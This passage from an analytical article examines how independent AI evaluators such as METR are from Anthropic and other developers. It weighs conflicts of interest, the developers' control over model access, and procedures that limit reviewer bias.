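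Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

In a September newsletter article, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) disputed METR's independence. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Accountants would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

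The last objection, that Anthropic could end METR's access, is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could publicise the decision, which would embarrass the company, but it could not force the company to let it back in.

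Evaluators that refuse payment from developers still depend on them for access to unreleased models. METR carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations it lists in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. SecureBio and the government institutes also needed the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

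METR has nevertheless published findings Anthropic might not have wanted, including its criticism of the August risk report and the extent of the redactions. The estimate that progress had doubled is weaker evidence of independence. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a company that wants its industry to slow down may not mind an evaluator agreeing that development is fast.

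Reviewers can also be biased towards finding danger. METR and SecureBio exist to study serious risks from AI, and a finding that the risks were negligible would make their work seem less necessary. Removing every financial tie to developers would not remove this incentive.

Good procedures can limit both kinds of bias. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Her company hosts AI models and is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, so she has an interest in how the role develops. When others can repeat a test, its results depend less on trust in the first tester. Hong and colleagues also registered their measures in advance and hid who produced each sample, which leaves less room for a reviewer's preferences.

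The choice of reviewers also affects which objections a company hears. OpenAI consulted AI evaluators, biosecurity scientists and a computer scientist about the open-weight model, and the testers of GPT-5.5 were also biosecurity scientists. Neither group included a scholar of past weapons programmes, such as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who might have asked whether the tests measured the right obstacle. Even if one had been included, OpenAI's rule that recommendations had to improve its tests within 14 working days would have excluded most such questions.
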